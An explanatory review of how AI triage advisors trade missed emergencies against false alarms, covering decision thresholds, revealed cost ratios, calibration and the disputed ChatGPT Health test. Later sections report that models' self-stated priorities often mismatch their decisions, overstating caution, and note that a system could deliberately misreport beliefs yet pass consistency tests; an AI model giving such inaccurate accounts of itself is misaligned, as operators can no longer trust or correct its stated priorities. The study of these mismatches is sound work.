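# Giving AI advisors explicit priorities before they recommend: prompting, fine-tuning, external thresholds and combinations

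## Why a recommendation needs priorities as well as a prediction

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise people on decisions where a mistake can do serious harm, such as whether a patient should go to hospital, whether a bank should block a payment, or whether a college should step in before a student drops out. Many of these systems are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. Their advice needs a probability, which is an estimate of how likely it is that the patient is seriously ill or the payment fraudulent. It also needs a priority, which is a judgement of how bad each kind of mistake would be. Most of the direct experiments on how such systems get their priorities, and how people can set them, are reported in preprints from 2026. These experiments are mostly medical, and most come from one group of researchers at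 Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) use emergency triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, as their main example. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, they gave a range of models 1,248 variants of written cases. In one case, a 58-year-old man passed red urine once this morning, without pain. His urine is now clear, he feels fine, and he used to smoke. He wants to know whether he should go to the emergency department immediately.

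Suppose a model estimates a 0.3 probability that a patient needs emergency care (an invented figure). That probability alone does not determine whether the model should send him in. Telling a patient who needs emergency care to stay at home is a *missed case*, or false negative. Sending in a patient who does not need it is a *false alarm*, or false positive. Two doctors can agree on 0.3 and still disagree about the referral because one gives more weight to avoiding a missed case. The *cost ratio* expresses this weight as the cost of a missed case relative to the cost of a false alarm, so 5:1 means that a missed case is five times as bad.

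### The decision rule

Write $p$ for the probability that the patient needs emergency care, $C_{FN}$ for the cost of a missed case and $C_{FP}$ for the cost of a false alarm. Correct decisions count as costing nothing. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, compare the expected cost of each action, which is the average cost over many patients like this one:

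- Acting (sending him) goes wrong only if he does not need care, which has probability $1-p$. Its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$.
- Holding (not sending him) goes wrong only if he does need care, which has probability $p$. Its expected cost is $p\,C_{FN}$.

Acting is at least as good as holding when $(1-p)\,C_{FP} \le p\,C_{FN}$. Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $C_{FP} \le p\,(C_{FP}+C_{FN})$, and dividing through gives the rule:

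$$\text{act when } p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The fraction on the right is the *decision threshold*. Only the ratio of the two costs matters to it, so nobody has to say what a missed emergency costs in pounds or in years of life. With a cost ratio of $r$:1 the threshold is simply $1/(1+r)$. For the man with $p = 0.3$, counting the cheaper of the two errors as one unit, the rule gives:

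| Cost ratio | Decision threshold | Expected cost of sending him | Expected cost of not sending him | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 1/11 (about 0.09) | 0.7 | 3.0 | Send |
| 5:1 | 1/6 (about 0.17) | 0.7 | 1.5 | Send |
| 1:1 | 1/2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Do not send |
| 1:5 | 5/6 (about 0.83) | 3.5 | 0.3 | Do not send |
| 1:10 | 10/11 (about 0.91) | 7.0 | 0.3 | Do not send |

Anyone who thinks a missed emergency is more than 7/3 times as bad as a wasted visit should send him, so people who agree on every medical fact can still reasonably disagree about whether he should go. Doctors already weigh harms this way without the formula. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable because delay can kill, with toxic chemotherapy, for which they want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis.

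The formula can also be used to work out a cost ratio from a threshold. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a doctor who treats everyone with at least a 5% chance of disease, and so behaves as if an untreated case were 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. A system that gives yes-or-no answers therefore has at least a rough cost ratio even if nobody gave it one, because its answers have to switch from no to yes at some probability. Classifiers use a probability threshold of 0.5 by default, which treats the two errors as equally bad. According to *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, this default is most likely not the best choice for the task.

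A *revealed cost ratio* is the cost ratio that best explains a set of decisions, given the probabilities behind them. A language model's *default priority* is the ratio its decisions imply when nobody has stated one. A *stated priority* is a trade-off that someone has explicitly given the system, and *steering* means moving the system's decisions toward it. In the triage study, default priorities varied substantially from model to model.

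### Where the two costs come from

The harms in the formula are differences between outcomes. Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, gives the example of a patient who may have a deep venous thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. He estimates that an untreated clot kills 10% of patients in the short term and a treated one 2%, while the treatment itself kills 1% of people who had no clot, through bleeding. The harm of missing a clot is therefore 8 percentage points of mortality, not 10, because treatment would not have saved the other 2. The ratio is 8:1, so the threshold is 1/9, or 11.1%. A doctor who is unsure of the ratio but confident that it lies between 15:1 and 5:1 gets thresholds from about 6% to about 17%. The uncertainty about the ratio matters only for patients whose probability of having a clot falls within that range.

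If treatment achieves nothing, missing a case adds no harm, however bad the disease is, and the threshold rises to 1. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* cites an ovarian cancer trial in which doctors detected a rise in a blood marker earlier and began chemotherapy earlier, but overall survival did not improve. Judged on survival alone, the earlier detection gave no reason to start treatment earlier.

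Another mistake is to count the same profit or loss twice. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which sets out the same rule for machine learning, Elkan (2001) warns against measuring different costs from different starting points. A bank that loses 5 units when a borrower defaults and earns 1 when a borrower repays should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 1/6. If it records the lost profit as a cost of refusing a good customer and also credits the profit when it lends to one, it counts the same unit twice. The ratio then falls from 5:1 to 5:2, and the threshold rises from 1/6 to 2/7.

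People will not agree on one ratio, even with careful bookkeeping. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) reports that most patients rate a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, but that individuals range from accepting no extra bleeds to accepting 22 to avoid a single clot. In the paper's worked example, the drug becomes worthwhile at a 5.9% risk of a new clot if bleeds and clots are weighted equally, but at a 0.3% risk for the patient who would accept 22 bleeds. The triage study similarly notes that a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different trade-offs.

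### Operating points, ranking and calibration

The threshold determines the decision for individual patients. Its effect on a whole population depends on how well the model's probabilities separate patients who need care from those who do not.

The triage study's main analysis used 576 case variants, 64 of them emergencies. If the model refers each case whose predicted probability of being an emergency exceeds a threshold, it refers nobody at a threshold of 1. As the threshold falls towards 0, it refers more of the 64 emergencies but also more of the 512 non-emergencies, until it refers everyone. The *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots the share of emergencies referred against the share of non-emergencies referred. Each threshold gives one pair of rates, an *operating point* on the curve, and a cost ratio is a way to choose among these points.

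The best operating point also depends on how common emergencies are. Flach (2007), in *UAI'07 tutorial on ROC analysis*, gives the slope of the lines along which total loss stays constant, and we can calculate it for the vignettes. Catching one percentage point more of the emergencies means catching 0.64 more patients, which reduces the loss by 3.2 units at 5:1. One percentage point more of false alarms means 5.12 more patients, which adds 5.12 units. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces total loss only while the curve gains more than 1.6 points of emergencies caught for each point of false alarms. In a service where one caller in a hundred has an emergency, the curve would have to gain almost 20 points.

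The probability threshold stays at 1/6 in both places, but the probabilities ought to change. Elkan proves how an estimate should change with the base rate, assuming that emergencies look the same in both populations and that non-emergencies do too. If 0.3 was right for our patient where one case in nine is an emergency, as in the vignettes, then the estimate should be about 0.03 where one in a hundred is. A model that still outputs 0.3 there will send in far too many people for the cost ratio its operators chose.

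Some popular statistical shortcuts hide a priority in the same way. The Youden index picks the operating point with the largest gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates. *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics* criticizes it for ignoring both the prevalence of the disease and the consequences of misdiagnosis. Without anyone choosing these weights, the index counts a missed emergency as 8 times as bad as a false alarm in the vignettes, and 99 times as bad where one caller in a hundred has an emergency.

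*Discrimination* is how well a model ranks riskier cases above safer ones. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) showed that this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. *Calibration* is how closely a model's probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If a model is well calibrated, about three in ten of the patients it gives a 0.3 probability of needing emergency care will need it.

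A model can have good discrimination or good calibration without the other. Halving every probability a good model reports leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but our patient's probability drops to 0.15, below the 5:1 threshold. A model that gives all 576 vignettes the same probability, 64/576 or about 0.11, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all, so the rule refers nobody at 5:1 and everyone at 10:1. In the triage study, the models shown in the main comparison ranked cases very well, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99, but most of the models tested were poorly calibrated. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a model will make the right call at a given cost ratio.

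### Three faults behind one wrong answer

Suppose the correct probability for our patient is 0.3 and the hospital's ratio is 5:1, so the right advice is to go. If a model tells him to stay at home, the mistake could be in any of three places.

- The probability was wrong. The model put his risk at 0.05, and at 0.05 staying at home is the correct choice. More priorities will not help here. If the model ranks patients badly, it needs better medical competence or more information about the patient. If it ranks them well and merely reports numbers that are too low, its developers can correct the scale, or find by experiment the cut-off on the model's own scale that works best.
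- The trade-off was wrong. The model reported 0.3 but behaved as if the two errors were equally bad. Better diagnosis would change nothing about this patient. Someone has to tell the model what the hospital's priorities are.
- The model failed to combine them. It reported 0.3, had the 5:1 ratio in its instructions, and still answered no. The remedy is to train the model to apply the rule, or to take the arithmetic away from it and do it in ordinary code.

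That last case lacks *coherence*, which is agreement among the model's reported probability, the stated priority and the action it chooses. A coherent model can still be badly wrong about medicine.

A model can also combine probabilities and stakes wrongly in a subtler way, by changing the probability itself when the stakes are mentioned. The training study by Yamin and colleagues measures this as belief distortion, the gap between the probability a model gives from the evidence alone and the one it gives when it is also told the stakes. The small models tested in the study did this, and also acted against the probabilities they had just stated. Such errors can cancel out in some cases. For example, a model that doubles its probabilities when the stakes sound serious, and refers only patients above 0.5, will correctly refer our patient, whose risk of 0.3 becomes 0.6. But it will wrongly send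 home the next patient, whose true risk of 0.2 is above the correct threshold of 1/6 but only doubles to 0.4.

The final answer is "no" in all three cases, so counting wrong answers can't distinguish the faults. The triage study distinguishes them by asking the model two questions in separate conversations. One asks for the probability that the patient needs emergency care, without mentioning consequences or actions. The reply is the model's *expressed probability*. The other asks only for a decision.

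Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only 48% of clear emergencies and unnecessarily referred about 10% of non-emergencies. Yamin and colleagues reanalysed the cases and attribute much of the failure to how the service traded missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals, rather than to medical incompetence. Their evidence is that the model reportedly behind the service ranked the same patients very well. But at the same false-alarm rate, using that model's own probabilities would have caught more emergencies than the service did, so no single weighting of the two errors accounts for the gap. Yamin's team also had no access to the version of the service that Ramaswamy's team tested, or to its hidden instructions.

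### From expected utility to the 2026 recommendation

The practice of separating probabilities from values predates AI. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. Utility is a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. Leonard Savage extended the argument in *The Foundations of Statistics* to cases where the probabilities are the decision-maker's own degrees of belief. The expected-cost rule is the simplest useful case of their theory, with two actions, two states of the world and utilities written as costs.

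Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this threshold into medicine. Djulbegovic and colleagues credit the single treatment threshold to the pair's 1975 paper, which gives it as $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and $H$ the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the formula above, with $B$ as the loss from a missed case and $H$ as the loss from a false alarm. Pauker and Kassirer's better-known article, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of testing first, which produced two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat at once above the upper one, and test in between. In Habbema's clot example, a near-certain test that kills 0.2% of patients is worth running for anyone whose probability of a clot lies between 2.5% and 80%, which is most of the range. For an AI advisor, the nearest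 equivalent to a test is often a follow-up question, which does far less harm than a risky scan, so the range of probabilities in which the advisor should ask before recommending should often be wide.

Djulbegovic and colleagues concede that clinicians never adopted the method at the bedside, although charts meant to make it easy had existed for more than two decades. They think doctors probably do act on thresholds, but each on a different one, and that this explains part of the large variation in medical practice. Doctors have not usually been asked to state their priorities, so if we ask AI systems to state theirs, we are expecting more of them than of doctors.

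The triage study by Yamin and colleagues nonetheless asks for explicitness. It recommends that a system should receive explicit priorities, or elicit them, before it recommends an action. The authors name four ways of putting the priorities into effect:

- prompting, which states the trade-off in the model's instructions;
- fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples;
- external thresholds, where the model supplies only a probability and a rule outside it makes the decision;
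- hybrid designs that mix these.

If nobody has specified the trade-off, the system should ask, or else fall back on a clearly stated default that favours safety.

The case for explicit priorities seems strong on the narrow point that a system will apply some trade-off regardless, so people may as well see it. The safety fallback is more debatable. "Safety" here means avoiding missed cases, and weighting those 10:1 against unnecessary referrals sends in everyone with a risk above 9%, which makes others in a crowded department wait longer. The fallback's advantage is that people can see it and dispute it. The designers of a triage prototype described by INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, openly accept more precautionary checks to avoid missing life-threatening conditions.

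### What a single cost ratio leaves out

Two actions and two states are often too few. Real triage includes intermediate recommendations, such as seeing a doctor within a day or two, and missing a heart attack is worse than missing a kidney stone. The triage study left 384 variants out of its main analysis because physicians agreed that the patient needed urgent attention but were unsure whether that meant the emergency department. When a wider analysis counted such cases as emergencies, the AUROCs of the main models fell to between 0.88 and 0.94. Once there are several outcomes, someone has to specify how bad each combination of action and outcome would be.

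Costs can also differ from case to case. In an example from Elkan, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. The probability of fraud above which the bank should refuse is then about 23% for a $50 payment and under 4% for a $1,000 payment, so a fixed cost ratio would be wrong for nearly every transaction.

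A less obvious difficulty is that the rule needs the probability and the costs to be independent of each other, which depends on how a "case" is defined. Using data from a trial of a blood thinner, Djulbegovic and colleagues calculate that doctors should prescribe it only when the probability of disease exceeds 83%. This figure is absurd, and it arises because new clots both define the disease and are the harm that treatment prevents. If the underlying condition is instead treated as certain and the threshold is set on the risk of a new clot, the threshold falls to 5.9%. The triage experiments may have a mild version of this problem. The model is asked for the probability that the patient "genuinely" needs to be in the emergency room now, and deciding what counts as "need" already involves some judgement about the stakes. If a model gives a higher probability because a missed emergency would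 be terrible, applying a 5:1 ratio counts that concern twice.

A single ratio also doesn't show who is harmed by each kind of error. A missed case harms the patient, while much of the burden of a false alarm falls on other patients and on whoever pays.

Rights and rules do not fit into the ratio. A competent adult who understands the risk may refuse to go to hospital, and nobody may force him to go, whatever the value of $p$. A hospital may not set a higher threshold for patients of one race because their unnecessary visits cost it more. Expressing such rules as infinite costs makes the formula useless. An infinite cost on missed cases lowers the threshold to zero, so the system sends everybody, and infinite costs on both sides leave the threshold undefined. It works better to treat these rules as limits on which actions are available, and to compare expected costs only among the actions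 that remain.

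## What models do when no priority is stated

Suppose a clinic installs a language model without telling it how to weigh missed emergencies against wasted visits. The model will still send some callers to hospital and advise others to stay at home. Anyone who knows the probability of an emergency that the model assigns to each caller can use those choices to work out how many wasted visits the model treats as being as bad as one missed emergency. That number is the model's default priority, and the clinic has accepted it even if nobody there knows what it is.

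### Working back from decisions to a cost ratio

The method needs two answers for each case, an expressed probability and a yes-or-no decision. In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues get these in the separate conversations described earlier. They leave costs out of the probability question because mentioning them might influence the number.

Real decisions don't switch cleanly from no to yes at one probability. The same model may refer one patient at 0.18 and hold back another at 0.22. The researchers therefore fit a *logit choice model*, a standard tool in economics in which expected costs drive the choice and chance accounts for the rest. With $\beta$ for the amount of randomness, and the other symbols as before, it gives the probability of a referral as

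$$\Pr(\text{refer}\mid p)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\dfrac{p\,C_{FN}-(1-p)\,C_{FP}}{\beta}\right)}$$

The top of the inner fraction is the expected cost of holding minus the expected cost of referring. When the two are equal, the model refers half the time, and this happens exactly at the decision threshold. So the analyst fits the S-shaped curve to the decisions, finds the probability $t$ at which it crosses 50%, and converts it into a cost ratio of $(1-t)/t$. These invented figures show how it works:

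| Probability the model reports | Share of such patients it refers |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.10 | 12% |
| 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.30 | 88% |
| 0.40 | 98% |

The curve crosses 50% at 0.20, so the default priority is 0.8/0.2, or 4:1.

The fit cannot determine the sizes of the two costs, because multiplying both costs and $\beta$ (the amount of randomness) by the same number leaves the curve unchanged. Costs of 16 and 4 with $\beta = 1$ produce the curve in the table, and so do costs of 160 and 40 with $\beta = 10$. Analysts therefore fix $\beta$ at 1 and report only ratios.

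The ratio also doesn't show how reliably the model applies it. A much flatter curve that also crossed 50% at 0.20 would give the same 4:1 ratio, although the model might refer a third of the patients it rates at 0.05 and only three quarters of those it rates at 0.40. A ratio therefore needs to be reported with the share of decisions that follow the rule it implies. In the triage study, that share was generally between 80% and 100%.

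The estimate can also be imprecise when too few patients have probabilities near the model's threshold. Suppose a model never reports a probability between 0.1 and 0.6, and refers everyone above that range and nobody below it. Every threshold in the range then fits its decisions equally well, so the cost ratio could be anything from 9:1 to 2:3.

### Checking the reported probabilities

The method assumes that the reported probability is the belief behind the decision. But the model generates the two as separate pieces of text, and they may not come from the same estimate. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions that the data should meet if they do, without assuming anything about the model's costs.

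If a model's reported probability captures everything it has extracted about the diagnosis, then among patients given the same probability, such as 0.3, those it diagnoses as ill should be ill no more often than the rest. If they are ill more often, the model's decisions use information that the probability leaves out. A higher reported probability should also make the model more likely to choose actions that are better when the patient is ill. The authors prove that data could have come from a roughly rational decision-maker who believed the reported probabilities if and only if the data meet both conditions.

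They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 on four medical tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. GPT-5 ran at two reasoning levels, which set how much working it generates before answering, and each level counted as a separate model. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information about the true diagnosis that the reported probability lacked, though often only a little. Adding the decision to the probability reduced the squared error of a statistical prediction of the diagnosis by about 5% on average for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, but by 15% for Llama. The decisions still contained extra information after the probabilities were recalibrated.

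The models did better on whether decisions move with the number. Decisions clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the weaker form of the condition. Yamin and colleagues note that Pal and colleagues (2025) earlier tested whether models bet on events in the direction of their stated beliefs, but without a formal account of how closely bets and beliefs should correspond.

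The probabilities were less consistent. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk without knowing one attribute, then again for each value that attribute could take. The average of the later estimates, weighted by how likely the model thinks each value is, should equal the first estimate. The models, including those that had done well on the decision tests, typically missed by much more than a statistical baseline did.

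Passing the tests would not prove that a model holds the belief it reports. The authors describe a pass as closer to a failure to falsify the report, and a sufficiently sophisticated system could misreport on purpose and still pass. A ratio based on reported probabilities seems a fair summary of the stronger models' behaviour, though it is rougher for Llama.

Poor calibration causes a separate problem, even for a model that passes. Suppose a model halves every probability it reports but refers exactly those patients whose true risk is above 1/6. Its referrals are right for a 5:1 ratio, but its threshold in reported probabilities is 1/12, so the method returns 11:1. Most models in the triage study were poorly calibrated, so their revealed ratios describe how their decisions relate to the probabilities they report, and may not describe the trade-off patients get.

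### The ChatGPT Health test

A safety test of ChatGPT Health prompted the triage study. OpenAI launched the service within ChatGPT on 7 January 2026. According to the test's published peer-review file, OpenAI said the service was designed to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician" and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Within weeks of the launch, the company reported that about 40 million people a day were using it for health information, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

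Two days after the launch, a team at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York started testing it. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, used 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 conversations. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether the message included an anchoring remark (such as someone playing down the symptoms), and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as having no insurance.

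The service had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24–48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. It also had to explain itself in at most 150 words and give its confidence as a percentage. The prompt told it to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Three physicians had independently set the correct level for each vignette, with very close agreement. Half the vignettes had a single correct answer, and these are the results for them:

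| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The widely reported finding that the service under-triaged 52% of emergencies comes from the bottom row, where it missed 33 of 64. Those 64 responses cover only two illnesses. One patient, aged 36, has asthma and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The service failed to send this patient to the emergency department in 28 of 32 runs. The other patient has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The service missed this emergency in 5 of 32 runs, all in the version with laboratory results. When the team later added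 four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), the service was right in all 128 runs.

The model's explanations for the asthma patient often named the danger. In one, it identified the raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The model may have poor medical judgment, or it may have recognized a substantial risk but required a higher one before recommending the emergency department. It is impossible to tell which from the letters alone.

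The confidence percentages averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and they no longer predicted accuracy once the team compared responses to the same vignette. They also can't be used as $p$ in the decision rule, because confidence in having picked the right letter is different from the probability of an emergency.

Some of the service's behaviour would be hard to describe with any fixed ratio. Among vignettes with two acceptable answers, an anchoring remark raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Race and gender had no statistically significant effect, but there were too few errors to rule out an important one. The service was meant to show an alert directing suicidal users to a crisis line. For a patient with suicidal thoughts and an identified method, the alert appeared in all 16 runs without laboratory results and none of the 16 with them.

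One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that the emergencies covered only two conditions, and that variations that barely change the output don't count as 960 separate tests. Both criticisms seem right, and they apply equally to later work that uses the same cases.

### What the reanalysis adds

Yamin and colleagues wanted to know whether the service had misjudged the patients or weighed the errors badly. They reduced the four letters to one question, whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, and put it to two models from each of three developers: GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and V4 Pro and V4 Flash from DeepSeek. They ran each model at three reasoning levels, for a total of 18 configurations. They used GPT-5-mini as the stand-in for ChatGPT Health because the Mount Sinai team's log listed it as the underlying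 model. Its decisions also matched the service's published decisions more often than the other models' did.

The models' high AUROCs show that they ranked the cases well. They differed more in their threshold for referral. With no stated priority, ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies and referred about 10% of the other patients, while the other models in the main comparison caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and referred 12% to 28% of the other patients.

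The researchers estimated the default priorities from all 1,248 case variants, since comparing a model's decisions with its own probabilities doesn't require a correct answer from a physician. The defaults favoured avoiding missed emergencies, with weightings that ranged from moderate to strong. They varied between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. A clinic that raises the reasoning level to improve medical judgement may therefore change its referral policy unintentionally.

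These defaults do not fit well with the authors' view that much of the original failure came from an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals. GPT-5-mini was among the models whose defaults leaned towards safety, so the preference, if it existed, did not come simply from the underlying model. ChatGPT Health's undisclosed instructions and safeguards might have introduced it, or the service may have run a different version of the model.

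The form of the question might also explain it. The service could choose C, a doctor's appointment within a day or two, while GPT-5-mini had to answer yes or no. The original results do suggest that the service tended to choose the middle of the scale. It was too cautious with 83 of the 128 patients who could have stayed at home, but the published counts imply that it gave nearly all of those 83 a doctor's appointment they didn't need and sent almost none to the emergency department. A system that prioritised saving resources would not do that. A single ratio for "emergency department or not" can't represent this pattern, because it leaves out the cost of the appointments.

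No choice of threshold can close the gap between the service and GPT-5-mini's own curve. The authors suggest that the service may not have followed any single consistent trade-off. The gap was much smaller on the wider set of cases.

The high AUROCs also call for some caution. In the main analysis, models only had to rank two illnesses above sixteen others, which is a fairly easy test. The wider analysis, where the AUROCs were lower, has 20 emergency and 19 non-emergency scenarios, but it gets that variety by counting the borderline cases as emergencies.

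### The dispute over multiple choice

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), a group centred at Macquarie University in Sydney, argue instead in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that much of the 52% depends on the format in which the test made the service answer.

Their most striking evidence comes from their own asthma case. They gave it to each of five models 25 times with a forced choice of letter and 25 times with a free-text answer. In free text, all five recommended emergency care every time. When they had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care 4 times out of 25, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. The other two, both Claude models, chose it every time.

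A reviewer had raised this possibility before the Mount Sinai study was published. In the peer-review file, Ramaswamy's team replied that they had tested only one prompt template. They defended the fixed format as reproducible, but conceded that it might suppress the hedged advice people get in open conversation. They also argued that the service's true error rate was probably higher than they had measured, because real patients write less clearly than physicians. But real patients can also answer follow-up questions, which the test did not allow, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

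Fraile Navarro and colleagues then ran the original 60 vignettes through six models in four formats, and this time free text produced worse results. The right-hand column of the table covers the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes that the 52% figure is based on.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
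| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The 50% figure may not replicate the Mount Sinai result, because every "missed" emergency behind it was advice that two AI judges had scored as C. For the ketoacidosis patient without laboratory results, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached. By the study's keyword count, about 60% of all the free-text answers made going to hospital, or going sooner, depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

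In decision-theoretic terms, these answers recommend the option that Pauker and Kassirer added in 1980, which is to test first and act on the result. A four-letter scale has no category for this option, so advice to check your ketones now and advice to see a doctor tomorrow can both end up as a C.

The experiment has its own limits. Each format produced a new answer, so the differences between formats mix changes in the advice with changes in how the judges scored it. The group tested the models directly and had no access to ChatGPT Health. They also used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. ChatGPT Health had missed one emergency out of four on those variants, so 25% is a fairer comparison than 52%. The authors also softened their claim, changing "not model capability" in the paper's title to "not only model capability".

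They also question whether the asthma case was an emergency. The physician who audited a sample of their results did not think so. If that physician is right, 28 of the 33 misses in the original study were defensible advice. But this is one doctor disagreeing with three who had worked from published guidelines, so the label is open to dispute but not refuted.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) looks for the effect inside three small open models whose internal activity researchers can read. A simple classifier could use a model's activity while it processed the case description to pick out the vignettes for which emergency care was an acceptable answer, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00 whichever answer format followed. When the classifier used activity from the point of answering, the AUROC fell to between 0.80 and 0.88 in two of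 the models and to roughly chance in the third. So information about urgency was present, and the format seemed to matter mostly when the model turned that information into an answer. However, the classifier results do not show that the model uses this information, and when the researchers altered internal features linked to the format, at most 2 of 60 answers changed.

The two accounts partly agree, since both place much of the trouble in the step from medical assessment to advice. Yamin's team attributes this trouble to an unstated trade-off, which instructions can shift in capable models, while Fraile Navarro's group attributes it to the answer format and the scoring.

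The asthma experiment counts against the idea that a model has one fixed priority. A doctor with settled beliefs and values would not send a patient to hospital when writing a sentence and keep him at home when ticking a box. A default priority is better treated as a property of a model combined with a particular question and answer format. On that reading, the triage study measured defaults for yes-or-no questions, and its ratios may not carry over to a product that offers four options or writes free text. A product's default is best measured in the format the product uses, ideally over several turns of conversation, which none of these experiments included.

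The format critique is persuasive about the 52% figure, which depends heavily on two illnesses and one prompt. It is a much weaker objection to the broader finding that models with similar ranking ability make different trade-offs when nobody specifies one.

### Asking the model for its own priorities

Asking a model what cost ratio it uses would be much simpler. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, with the same four models and four medical tasks as the study of reported probabilities.

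The models could diagnose the patient as ill, diagnose the patient as not ill, or defer and make no diagnosis. Deferring also carries a penalty, so there are two ratios to estimate, missed case to false alarm and deferral to false alarm. Suppose the penalty is 5 for a missed case, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a deferral. Diagnosing illness then has the lowest expected penalty when the probability of illness is above 0.5, ruling it out has the lowest below 0.1, and deferring has the lowest in between. If the penalty for deferring is only 0.05, deferring is best between 0.01 and 0.95. If it is more than 5/6, deferring is never best.

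The researchers asked each model for its cost ratios both for the medical task in general and with a specific patient's details provided. They combined the reported ratios with the model's probabilities to work out which action would follow, then counted how often the model had chosen that action. They did the same with the ratios fitted to its decisions.

| Model | Match using ratios reported for the task | Match using ratios reported for the patient | Match using ratios fitted to decisions |
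|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The self-reports matched between 24% and 60% of decisions, while the fitted ratios matched between 61% and 82%. The incorrect reports tended to overstate how much worse the models considered a missed illness than a false alarm. A hospital that relied on such a report would think its system was more cautious about missed illness than it was.

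The comparison is somewhat unfair to the self-reports, because the researchers fitted the other ratios to the same decisions they then tried to match. Even so, the fitted ratios did only slightly better for Llama, at 61.3% against 60.4%. This may be because no set of ratios describes Llama's behavior well, rather than because Llama describes itself well.

Frequent deferral also makes the fitted ratios less informative. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, which pushed the estimated cost of deferring close to zero. The rule "always defer" would match most of such a model's decisions, so a high score shows little about how the model weighs a missed case against a false alarm. That ratio is also hard to estimate from so few diagnoses.

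When the researchers added random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the median fitted ratios changed by at most 2.5%. But a consistent bias, like that of the model that halves every probability, does not average out as random noise partly does.

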